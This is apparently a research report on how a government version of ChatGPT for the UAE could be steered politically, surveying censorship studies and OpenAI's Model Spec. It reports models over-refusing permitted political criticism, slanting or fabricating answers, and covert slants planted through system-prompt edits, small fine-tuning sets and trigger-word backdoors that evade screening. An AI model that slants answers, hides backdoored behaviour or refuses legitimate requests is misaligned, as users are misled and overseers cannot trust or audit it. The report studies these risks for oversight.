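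Refusals and omissions withhold content, whereas the slanted summary asserts a political line. Anyone would notice a refusal or a note. The official could find a silent omission by comparing the summary with the report's contents page, but that check wouldn't expose the slanted summary, because it mentions everything. Even checking each sentence might not expose it. The main charge in the 2024 trial was setting up a terrorist organisation, so a summary that dwells on the charge and says little about the criticism could mislead even if every sentence were accurate.

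This could hurt the government as well. If the official has to draft a reply to the report, a summary that plays down the criticism will lead to a bad reply.

### System prompts

The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model processes along with each request. An operator could add a line such as "When summarising foreign criticism of the UAE, lead with the government's response." If an official then asked for such a summary, the model would probably slant it accordingly. A different line could make the model refuse a request or omit information, with or without notifying the user.

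A political line is easy to write into a chatbot's instructions, and such instructions do change how models answer political questions. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to adopt a political persona and then gave them the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. Models with at least 70 billion parameters moved in the intended direction for both a right-authoritarian and a left-libertarian persona. Smaller models followed the right-authoritarian persona but gave mixed economic answers with the left-libertarian one. An exploratory run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern.

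Users normally cannot see the system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, 2025) points out that the people who run the chatbot may not see all of it either, because the model's provider, the company deploying it and outside developers can each add instructions without seeing the others'. In the UAE's case, those could be OpenAI, G42 and a ministry. An engineer at G42 might therefore not know why the chatbot had skipped the trial.

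The weakness of a system prompt is that a model may apply an instruction where it doesn't belong. This happened with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

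xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without permission, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had got round the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed it and promised more checks. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and it has since published Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

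People noticed the instruction because Grok raised the subject in response to unrelated questions. If it had done so only when asked about South Africa, many users would probably have assumed this was its normal answer. If xAI's account is right, one person with access can add political content to a popular chatbot with a single edit to a text file. OpenAI has ruled out using system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own public products, but a chatbot made for a government may not count as one.

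### Fine-tuning on chosen answers

The training that could teach ChatGPT Emirati Arabic could also teach it a content limit or a political slant, if the examples paired requests about human rights in the UAE with approved answers. An official who asked for a summary would then get a slanted one, even if the prompt contained no instruction to slant it. Most of the cost is paying people to write and approve the answers.

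It doesn't take many answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on between 50 and 200 questions and answers at a time. The answers leaned left or right on a narrow subject such as economics, in measured language and without mentioning parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers then asked about subjects that were not in the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored each answer's political lean from 0 to 1, and they compared the scores before and after training:

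| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 (leftward) |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 (rightward) |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice stressing structural causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Tuning the model on 50 pieces of human-resources advice shifted its political leaning almost as far as tuning it on 200 answers about economics. Even a "balanced" set of economics answers moved the model to the right. Nearly all the tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics, so a customer who checked only general ability would miss the political shift.

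The researchers also tried putting five of the training examples in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them. This produced most of the same shift on economics, but on other subjects it usually moved the model much less than fine-tuning did. A system prompt might therefore be the safer choice if the UAE wanted a political line on a few subjects and an otherwise normal ChatGPT.

These results have limits. On an outside survey of political opinions, the model's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts were also smaller in Google's Gemma 3. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the rightward shift mostly disappeared, while about half of the leftward shift remained. They also tested left and right positions, not loyalty to a government. A model could probably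 learn a government's line too, since *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models could represent positions more specific than left and right, though they didn't clearly distinguish some similar ones.

The best-known case of narrow training with broad effects involved computer code rather than politics. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, such as what to do about boredom, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

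In a control experiment, the code was the same but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the broad effect did not appear. The researchers hypothesize that the model learns from the apparent intent behind its training answers as well as their content. If that holds for politics, it might matter whether the approved answers say "the government's position is that the trial was fair" or "the trial was fair". The second wording could teach the model that misleading people is acceptable, though nobody seems to have tested this.

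Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a certain word appeared in the request. A political slant could likewise appear only when a question named the UAE. Outside testers who asked about human rights in general would then miss it.

The effects of fine-tuning can also be lost when a model is compressed. Perplexity, an American AI search company, fine-tuned the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to remove its political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the fine-tuned model answered freely at full numerical precision. But a compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. Perplexity had been serving the compressed copy to customers, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A limit added by fine-tuning might be lost in the same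 way, so the UAE would need to test the exact copy its officials use.

According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning often changes a model's Political Compass scores whatever the training data is about, so a changed score would be poor evidence that anyone had given ChatGPT a political line.

### Content filters

The simplest content filters look for listed words, and more elaborate ones use a second model to estimate whether a text breaks a rule. An input filter could find "human rights" and "UAE" in the official's request and block it before the chatbot started responding. An output filter would check the summary after the chatbot wrote it, and either replace the sentence about the trial with a notice or delete it. Filters work well for withholding content but poorly for asserting a political line, because that requires writing a slanted summary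 rather than just removing text.

The simplest filters block the most requests that the operator meant to allow. A word list that blocks requests to summarise a report criticising the government would also block an official's request for help rebutting it. A second model can make finer distinctions, but the operator has to run it on every message.

Chinese chatbots use filters on a large scale. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 politically sensitive queries to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. They used English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each query five times. By reading the traffic between the chatbot and the browser, they found filters on the request, after the web search and on the answer.

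Some of the services showed part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. Users get text as the model produces it, so a service that checks complete answers must either delay them all or occasionally withdraw one after it has been shown. Users can see that an answer has been removed, but the filter's message may explain little. DeepSeek's service for software developers sometimes returned only the words "Content Exists Risk", according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit that used 646 sensitive topics.

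When a filter blocks content, the operator can identify which rule it applied and attach a notice that names the law and describes what is missing. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises such notices in the products it provides directly to consumers.

### Control over what the chatbot can search

When a chatbot looks things up before it answers, an operator can remove websites from the results or restrict the search to an approved collection. If the human rights report is missing from that collection, the chatbot may reply that it can't find it. It may also summarise an older report from its training data, or use the government's published response, which would give the official a one-sided account without any change to the model.

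A list of approved sources is fairly easy to keep, though someone has to maintain it. The list covers whole documents or websites, so removing a newspaper because of its reporting on prisons also removes its football results. The list also has no effect if a user uploads an excluded report as a PDF, because the text is then part of the chatbot's input.

A careful user might notice that every cited source belongs to the state, but a missing source is harder to spot because search results don't list what the operator removed. Ablove and colleagues found that some of the Chinese services' search results reached the user's computer but never appeared on the screen.

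Restricting a chatbot's searches can also be innocent. A ministry whose chatbot answers visa questions has good reason to limit its searches to current visa rules, and the same setting would keep out the human rights report.

### Rules that depend on location

Location rules determine when the other limits apply. The service estimates the user's country, usually from the internet address or account details, and then loads that country's system prompt or filter. Albergotti described roughly this setup for global ChatGPT. The official in Abu Dhabi might get a summary with a notice that something was left out, while a colleague at the Emirati embassy in Geneva might get the full summary from the same model.

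The switch is cheap, but the company needs a separate set of rules for each country and lawyers to keep them current. The switch also treats a tourist, a journalist and a civil servant in Dubai alike. The two colleagues could discover the rule by comparing answers, which makes location rules easier to expose than a slant trained into the model's weights.

OpenAI could attach the UAE version's rules to the Emirati government's accounts without having to work out where each user was, so an Emirati official in Geneva would get the restricted version too. Five Chinese chatbots likewise blocked content identically in tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lantern's summary of research by Ablove and colleagues, so users abroad also faced China's restrictions.

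### What tests of Chinese models found

China offers the best evidence of how these methods combine, because its government requires AI companies to restrict political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

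| Model | Origin | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five American models | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested predates China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and it refused least often. They say their comparison cannot prove the rules caused the difference.

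Besides refusing some questions, DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models in the same comparison. Some wrong answers disputed the question. Others left out the main point, such as a description of Chinese internet policy that never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A few were made up, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The limits also affected harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

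A model can refuse few prompts and still be under political control. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts about censored subjects. This shows that a Chinese developer could release a model with few refusals, but the test did not establish what the other 10,017 answers were like.

Researchers have since studied the content of other Qwen models' answers. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can process images, seven of them Chinese. They ran 21,708 trials using pictures and names connected with subjects such as Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. They scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's account, such as calling Xinjiang's detention facilities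 "vocational training centers".

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose. Alibaba may not have intended the change, because the four models also differ in size and the newest has a different design. Either way, users of the newer models see fewer signs of a limit.

The framing was most common, at 36.5 per cent, when the researchers showed no picture and asked a model to introduce a person or subject by name, which is the condition closest to the Emirati official's request. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds of the framing in every model, including the two from outside China, so some of it probably comes from the training text and not from anyone's instructions.

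The study also shows why a political line is hard to measure. Pan and Xu could count refusals with a short list of phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that even this can mislead, since a model may decline only because it doesn't know the politician in question. A slanted answer contains no such phrases, so Yang and colleagues had two advanced models judge every response, and checked a sample against human experts. The Chinese models framed things the state's way more often than the other models did, by a factor of 1.6 according to one judge's labels and 3.2 according to the second's.

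A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a political line built into it. In tests about Taiwan's status, DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while the older DeepSeek Chat had scored 5 in Chinese. R1's reasoning included the line "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The test had only ten questions, but a filter could not have put that sentence in the middle of the model's reasoning. An official using ChatGPT would have less evidence of this kind, since OpenAI normally shows users a summary of the reasoning, not the full text.

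### Why full compliance is hard to guarantee

A model chooses each word partly by chance, so it may follow a rule in one answer and break it in another, even when the question is the same. If it starts the official's summary with "The report criticises", it will probably go on to mention the trial, but if it starts with "The report welcomes", it may leave the trial out. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved.

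*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this affects refusals. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help partly or help fully changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests. The models were most consistent where the rule was clear. Their decisions never changed on requests about self-harm, but did on 89 per cent of those about copyrighted text, probably because it is hard to say where a permitted quotation ends.

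A ban on damaging the state's reputation is at least as vague as copyright. A model trained to follow it would probably handle jokes at the president's expense consistently but summaries of human rights reports erratically. The models in Larsen's tests had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and ChatGPT may well be more consistent.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely word, but it doesn't remove the variation. In Larsen's tests, 5 to 12 per cent of requests still got different decisions, although some of these differences came from the model judging the answers. One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two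 fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chatbot's servers add up huge quantities of numbers, in an order that can depend on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. The order can slightly change the result. When two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the chatbot picks, and so the rest of the answer. The official's summary could therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the service was that morning.

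Engineers can make a chatbot give the same answer to the same wording by having its servers add numbers in a fixed order. One method slows the main calculations by about 20 per cent, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). But if the answer breaks a rule, the chatbot will repeat it every time, and a slightly different question may still get a different result.

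Small failure rates add up quickly. Suppose the model breaks a rule once in every 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject, and that each answer is independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 such requests without a failure is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent

For 5,000 requests it is below 1 per cent. People can also deliberately get around these limits, which makes the real rate higher.

This is why Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone cannot satisfy a strict censorship law, and why Chinese companies add filters. Filters that check the model's answers are also inconsistent. Of 349 queries blocked at the answer stage across the five services, only 29 were blocked every time, according to Lantern. Filters that check the user's request are more reliable because the request doesn't change between runs. With these filters, four of the five services blocked exactly the same requests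 in all five runs. But an input filter has to act before anyone knows what the model would have answered.

OpenAI could agree with the UAE on a maximum failure rate for a fixed set of questions, asking each one many times and repeating the test whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the filter. It could not honestly promise that the chatbot would never produce a forbidden sentence. Such a test is fairly simple to run for refusals and omissions, but to test for a political line, the two sides would first have to write down what the line is.

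## Do chatbots already avoid criticising restrictive governments?

Some of the models behind chatbots already avoid criticising restrictive governments, even though nobody has tuned them for a government. Two large 2026 studies found signs of this. One counted refusals in English, and the other compared how favourable a model's answers were in different languages. Neither covered the UAE, but both affect how anyone could judge a ChatGPT made for its government.

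### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board rules on which posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three, funds the Board through an independent trust. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies with seven requests in March 2026. One of the models was Meta's, and the Board says Meta had no part in the research.

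The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely use them. For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution and the government in general. They made every request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

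| Type of request | What the researchers asked for | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical material | A protest flyer; a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion, yes or no | Has the target done a good job? Are there good reasons to protest? Should I support it? | 41% | 41% |
| Violence | An argument that violence is justified; a limerick depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

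Only the flyers and limericks showed a clear gap. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, as expected with only ten places.

The average also hides large differences between models. The Board's text gives rates for eight of the ten:

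| Model | Refused critical material, permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's name for version 4.5) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 is the most relevant model here because it was the first that OpenAI listed as running on computers inside the UAE. It refused almost a quarter of the requests, at nearly the same rate for both groups. On this evidence, it is cautious about political attacks in general and gives restrictive governments no special protection.

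The Board's text gives no overall rate for GPT-5 mini, the other OpenAI model in the test. A separate table on Taiwan seems to have several labels in the wrong rows, since the figures marked "GPT-5 mini" work out at the 23 per cent that the text gives for GPT-5.2. If the row marked "GPT-5.2" belongs to GPT-5 mini, then GPT-5 mini refused about 31 per cent of requests about the permissive places.

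The Board published its country-by-country rates only as a chart. Taiwan's law protects political criticism, but Taiwan had the fifth-highest rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 per cent of those about the other four permissive places.

### What the refusals mean for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia was the only Gulf state in the test. The UAE would probably have qualified as restrictive, given its laws on insulting rulers and its use of them against critics such as Ahmed Mansoor, but that doesn't mean the Saudi results apply to it. Even for one Saudi target, refusal rates varied between models. When the researchers asked each model five times for a flyer criticising Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, Gemini 3 Pro four times and Llama 4 Maverick once.

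Refusing to criticise a government is also different from approving of it. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. GPT-5 mini gave 35 clear opinions about Saudi Arabia's leaders and institutions, and none was favourable. However, the models were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive than when it was permissive. The written reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of those answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12 per cent of the equivalent answers about permissive places.

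The Board argues that the models carry restrictive speech laws into free countries, because its researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address. That argument is weaker for the flyers than for the limericks. A model reached through an API normally receives only the text of a request, so it probably received no sign that the user was in Australia. The flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in a country such as Saudi Arabia. A user who writes that may well be there and could be imprisoned for handing out the flyer. Most of the models did refuse flyers more often than limericks.

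The researchers also switched off the cloud providers' extra content filters and used a system prompt telling the model to follow instructions exactly. They tested the models that companies build products on, so someone using the ChatGPT app might see more or fewer refusals.

### How state media gets into a model

The second paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), looked at what the models learn from. Five of its six linked studies trace how Chinese state media influences a chatbot's answers.

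China's Publicity Department writes news stories and has newspapers print them. Other websites copy the text, and software that collects web pages for AI training picks up the copies. The researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain leaders and political bodies, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

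OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles,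 the new model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original almost 80 per cent of the time.

The difference could be large. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

### English compared with other languages

The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in English and Chinese. They translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

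The researchers also used models to judge which answer was more favourable. On China, GPT-4o picked the Chinese answer 72.6 per cent of the time for the smaller GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent of the time for its own answers. Claude Opus picked it 68.8 per cent of the time for the smaller Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent of the time for its own. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In these percentages, a small difference in tone counts as much as a flat contradiction.

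In one example from the research, reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), ChatGPT replied that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that this depends on how you define democracy when asked in Chinese.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, using 4,941 prompts about their leaders, institutions and political systems. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers differed little or were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues rely on the Chinese experiments to explain it. They have since repeated the memorisation, Chinese and cross-country tests on newer models and found similar results.

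None of the 37 countries is Arab. The researchers included a country only if at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers lived there, and Arabic's more than 400 million speakers are spread across many states. The UAE's tight control of its media suggests that answers in Arabic would be more favourable to it, but Arabic training data also includes Qatari, Egyptian and Saudi news, as well as material from exiles and foreign broadcasters, which often disagree with Abu Dhabi.

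The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, Tang reports, citing their blog. China's government wrote its articles to influence people, and their effect on AI seems to be unintended. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the study was also not evidence that AI companies were trying to please those governments. But the team expects governments to try to influence chatbots in future, now that the method looks likely to work.

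### Tests of Gulf politics

The most relevant test of Gulf politics comes from Qatar University. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 disputed issues. Four of them concern the Gulf:

| Question | GPT-5's answer | Models giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the blockade of Qatar justified? | No | 9 of 9 |
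| Are workers in the Gulf Arab monarchies treated fairly? | No | 9 of 9 |
| Is the kafala system, which ties migrant workers to a sponsor, abusive? | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| Is "Persian Gulf" the correct name? | Yes | 8 of 9 |

The UAE was one of the four countries that imposed the blockade in 2017, and it officially calls the water the "Arabian Gulf". GPT-5's answers therefore contradicted Emirati positions on at least two of the questions. Its position on all four questions stayed the same when the researchers reworded them, added arguments or translated prompts into local languages. None of the models changed sides on the blockade, including the seven that the researchers could test in Arabic.

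On other disputes, the language of the question did change the answer. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Switching to Arabic made no difference on the Qatar dispute, perhaps because both sides publish in Arabic.

This evidence is useful but thin. The researchers work in Qatar, the country that was blockaded, with Qatari funding, and they used only three wordings for each method. Most of their questions only required choosing a side. They didn't ask about Emirati rulers, political prisoners or elections, the subjects where a government would be most likely to want a political line. No published test seems to have compared English and Arabic answers on those subjects.

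Developers of Arabic models also run their own political tests. *Jais 2* (2026), the paper on the second generation of the UAE's Jais models, includes a safety test with a regional category, meant partly to check that answers treat both sides of sensitive political content fairly. The score is the share of answers that GPT-5 judged safe. A model could score well with either balanced or bland answers, so the score doesn't show how willing it is to criticise the UAE government.

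### Training data, legal caution or safety training

Training data is the best-supported explanation for the differences between languages, and it might also explain some refusals. English articles about Thailand's king often mention the crime of insulting him, so a model could learn to associate criticising him with breaking the law.

But training data can't easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of the requests about restrictive countries while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Google makes both and presumably trained them on much of the same text, so the difference probably comes from their later training.

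Companies may also have trained their models to avoid legal trouble. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws when it refused to produce a flyer against the Thai king. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it wouldn't write one about any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it wrote all five that the researchers requested about Donald Trump. And if Google had a policy of protecting the Thai king, the policy apparently didn't apply to Gemini 3 Flash.

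General safety training is a third possibility. Developers reward models for declining requests that could get someone hurt, and a model may then start declining any request that looks politically dangerous. This would fit the higher refusal rate for flyers and the results for Taiwan, where criticising the president is legal but the island's status is one of the most sensitive subjects in world politics.

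All three causes could be at work in the same model. The Oversight Board saw only the answers, which look the same whichever cause produced them. It suspects that weaker differences come from training data and more consistent ones from later training, but it didn't test this. Waight and colleagues did add state media to a model's training data, but they used a small open model and added the text at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence. Settling the question for GPT-5.2 would require retraining it without the suspect text or without part of its safety training, which only OpenAI could do.

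### Measuring what tuning changes

If the UAE version refused to criticise the Emirati government, the refusal might come from the ordinary model it was built on rather than from the tuning. Measuring the effect of tuning requires asking the model the same questions before and after tuning. The Llama 2 experiment did this by comparing each retrained copy with the original.

Questions about other countries are needed as well, because fine-tuning can make a model more cautious about everything. Suppose a tester asks for criticism of the UAE and of several comparable governments, and gets these invented refusal rates:

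| Model | UAE | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 20% |
| After tuning | 45% | 30% |

Someone who saw only the tuned model would find a 15-point gap and might blame all of it on the deal with Abu Dhabi. But the gap was already 10 points. The part specific to the UAE that appeared with tuning is:

(45 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points

The same calculation works for a score of how favourable the answers are, and that score matters more if the tuned model rarely refuses. The tester would need to run the calculation separately for English, Modern Standard Arabic and Emirati Arabic, since a slant could appear in only one of them.

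A handful of questions wouldn't be enough to show whether tuning had given the chatbot a political line. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) collected supportive, critical and neutral passages from 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But 88 per cent of all the variation came from differences between prompts given to the same model on the same topic in the same language. A tester who used one wording before tuning and a slightly different one afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the tuning.

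Tuning could also add an unintended slant. Emirati newspapers and government websites are a convenient source of text about local places, laws and customs. If OpenAI or G42 used a few thousand such articles to teach the model about the country, it might learn the government's view along with the facts. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2 with only 6,400 articles. They used low-rank adapters, a method that takes little computing power and would also suit a custom ChatGPT. A much larger model might well be harder to shift.

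OpenAI can make the comparison because it has both models. Outsiders would need access to the UAE version and the name of the model it was built from, and OpenAI has provided neither. They could still record how OpenAI's current models answer questions about the UAE, which would be worth doing soon because OpenAI regularly retires old models.

Even a perfect comparison of the ordinary model and the tuned version would measure only the difference between them. If the ordinary model already favoured the Emirati government in Arabic, a tuned version that scored the same would favour it just as much.

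## What do OpenAI's published rules allow?

Under OpenAI's published rules, global ChatGPT may leave out content that Emirati law forbids only if it tells the user that it has done so, and it may not adopt the government's political line. The rules for a government chatbot are looser, and some of the most important ones are unclear.

Most of the rules are in two documents. OpenAI published the first, a statement on localization called *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on 6 February 2026, the same day as Albergotti's story. The statement does not mention the UAE or G42. It summarises parts of the second, the Model Spec, a much longer public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

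### Two sets of promises

In the statement, OpenAI separates limits that apply to every deployment from promises about its own consumer products. The limits, which it calls red-line principles, expressly cover OpenAI for Countries, the programme that includes Stargate UAE. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. Another red line is a commitment to protect people's privacy when they use AI.

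The other promises cover first-party consumer products, meaning services that OpenAI itself provides directly to the public, such as global ChatGPT:

- People will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts".
- If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify anything it has added.

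The second and third promises can conflict. Suppose a resident of Dubai asks global ChatGPT to summarise a human rights report, and it leaves out the findings on the mass trial of 2024 but tells the user that something is missing. The summary is still more favourable to the government than the report was, so the balance of facts has changed. In the Model Spec, OpenAI allows for this by saying that localization must not override the more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI left that exception out of the February statement, so it promised slightly more there than in the Spec.

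### How the Model Spec ranks its rules

The Model Spec in force in February 2026 was dated 18 December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that version added principles for users under 18 and made minor edits, so its rules on politics and law should match those in the October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

Most rules in the Spec have one of five levels of authority, which determines who can change them. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds on its models through the API. G42 would be a developer if it used the API to supply a ministry's chatbot.

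| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not help manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | Root | Nobody |
| Obey applicable law, and tell users about legal omissions | System | OpenAI |
| Give regulated advice only as general information | Developer | OpenAI or a developer |
| Take an objective point of view; do not lie | User | OpenAI, a developer or a user |
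| Treat no topic as off limits | Guideline | Any of them, even by implication |

OpenAI gave the top two levels, root and system, equal authority until September 2025, when it put root above system. The change matters for the notice rule because that rule is at system level, so OpenAI could switch it off with its own system message, but G42 could not.

By default, OpenAI's objectivity rule requires the model to describe significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each, but developers can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a flat no, followed by an argument against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know who set the position. If G42 gave a similar instruction about hereditary monarchy, the result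 would be close to what one of Albergotti's sources said the UAE hoped for.

OpenAI's wording on sensitive topics is much stronger. It describes refusing to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda, because refusal favours the existing account. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model breaks the rule if it declines to answer or describes the square's parades and monuments without mentioning the massacre. Yet OpenAI made this rule a guideline, the lowest level, so a developer can easily set it aside. The consumer promise about localization doesn't protect it either, because that promise covers only rules above guideline level.

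### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent (which it calls the foundation), minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

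| Part of the Spec | Before | From 29 October 2026 |
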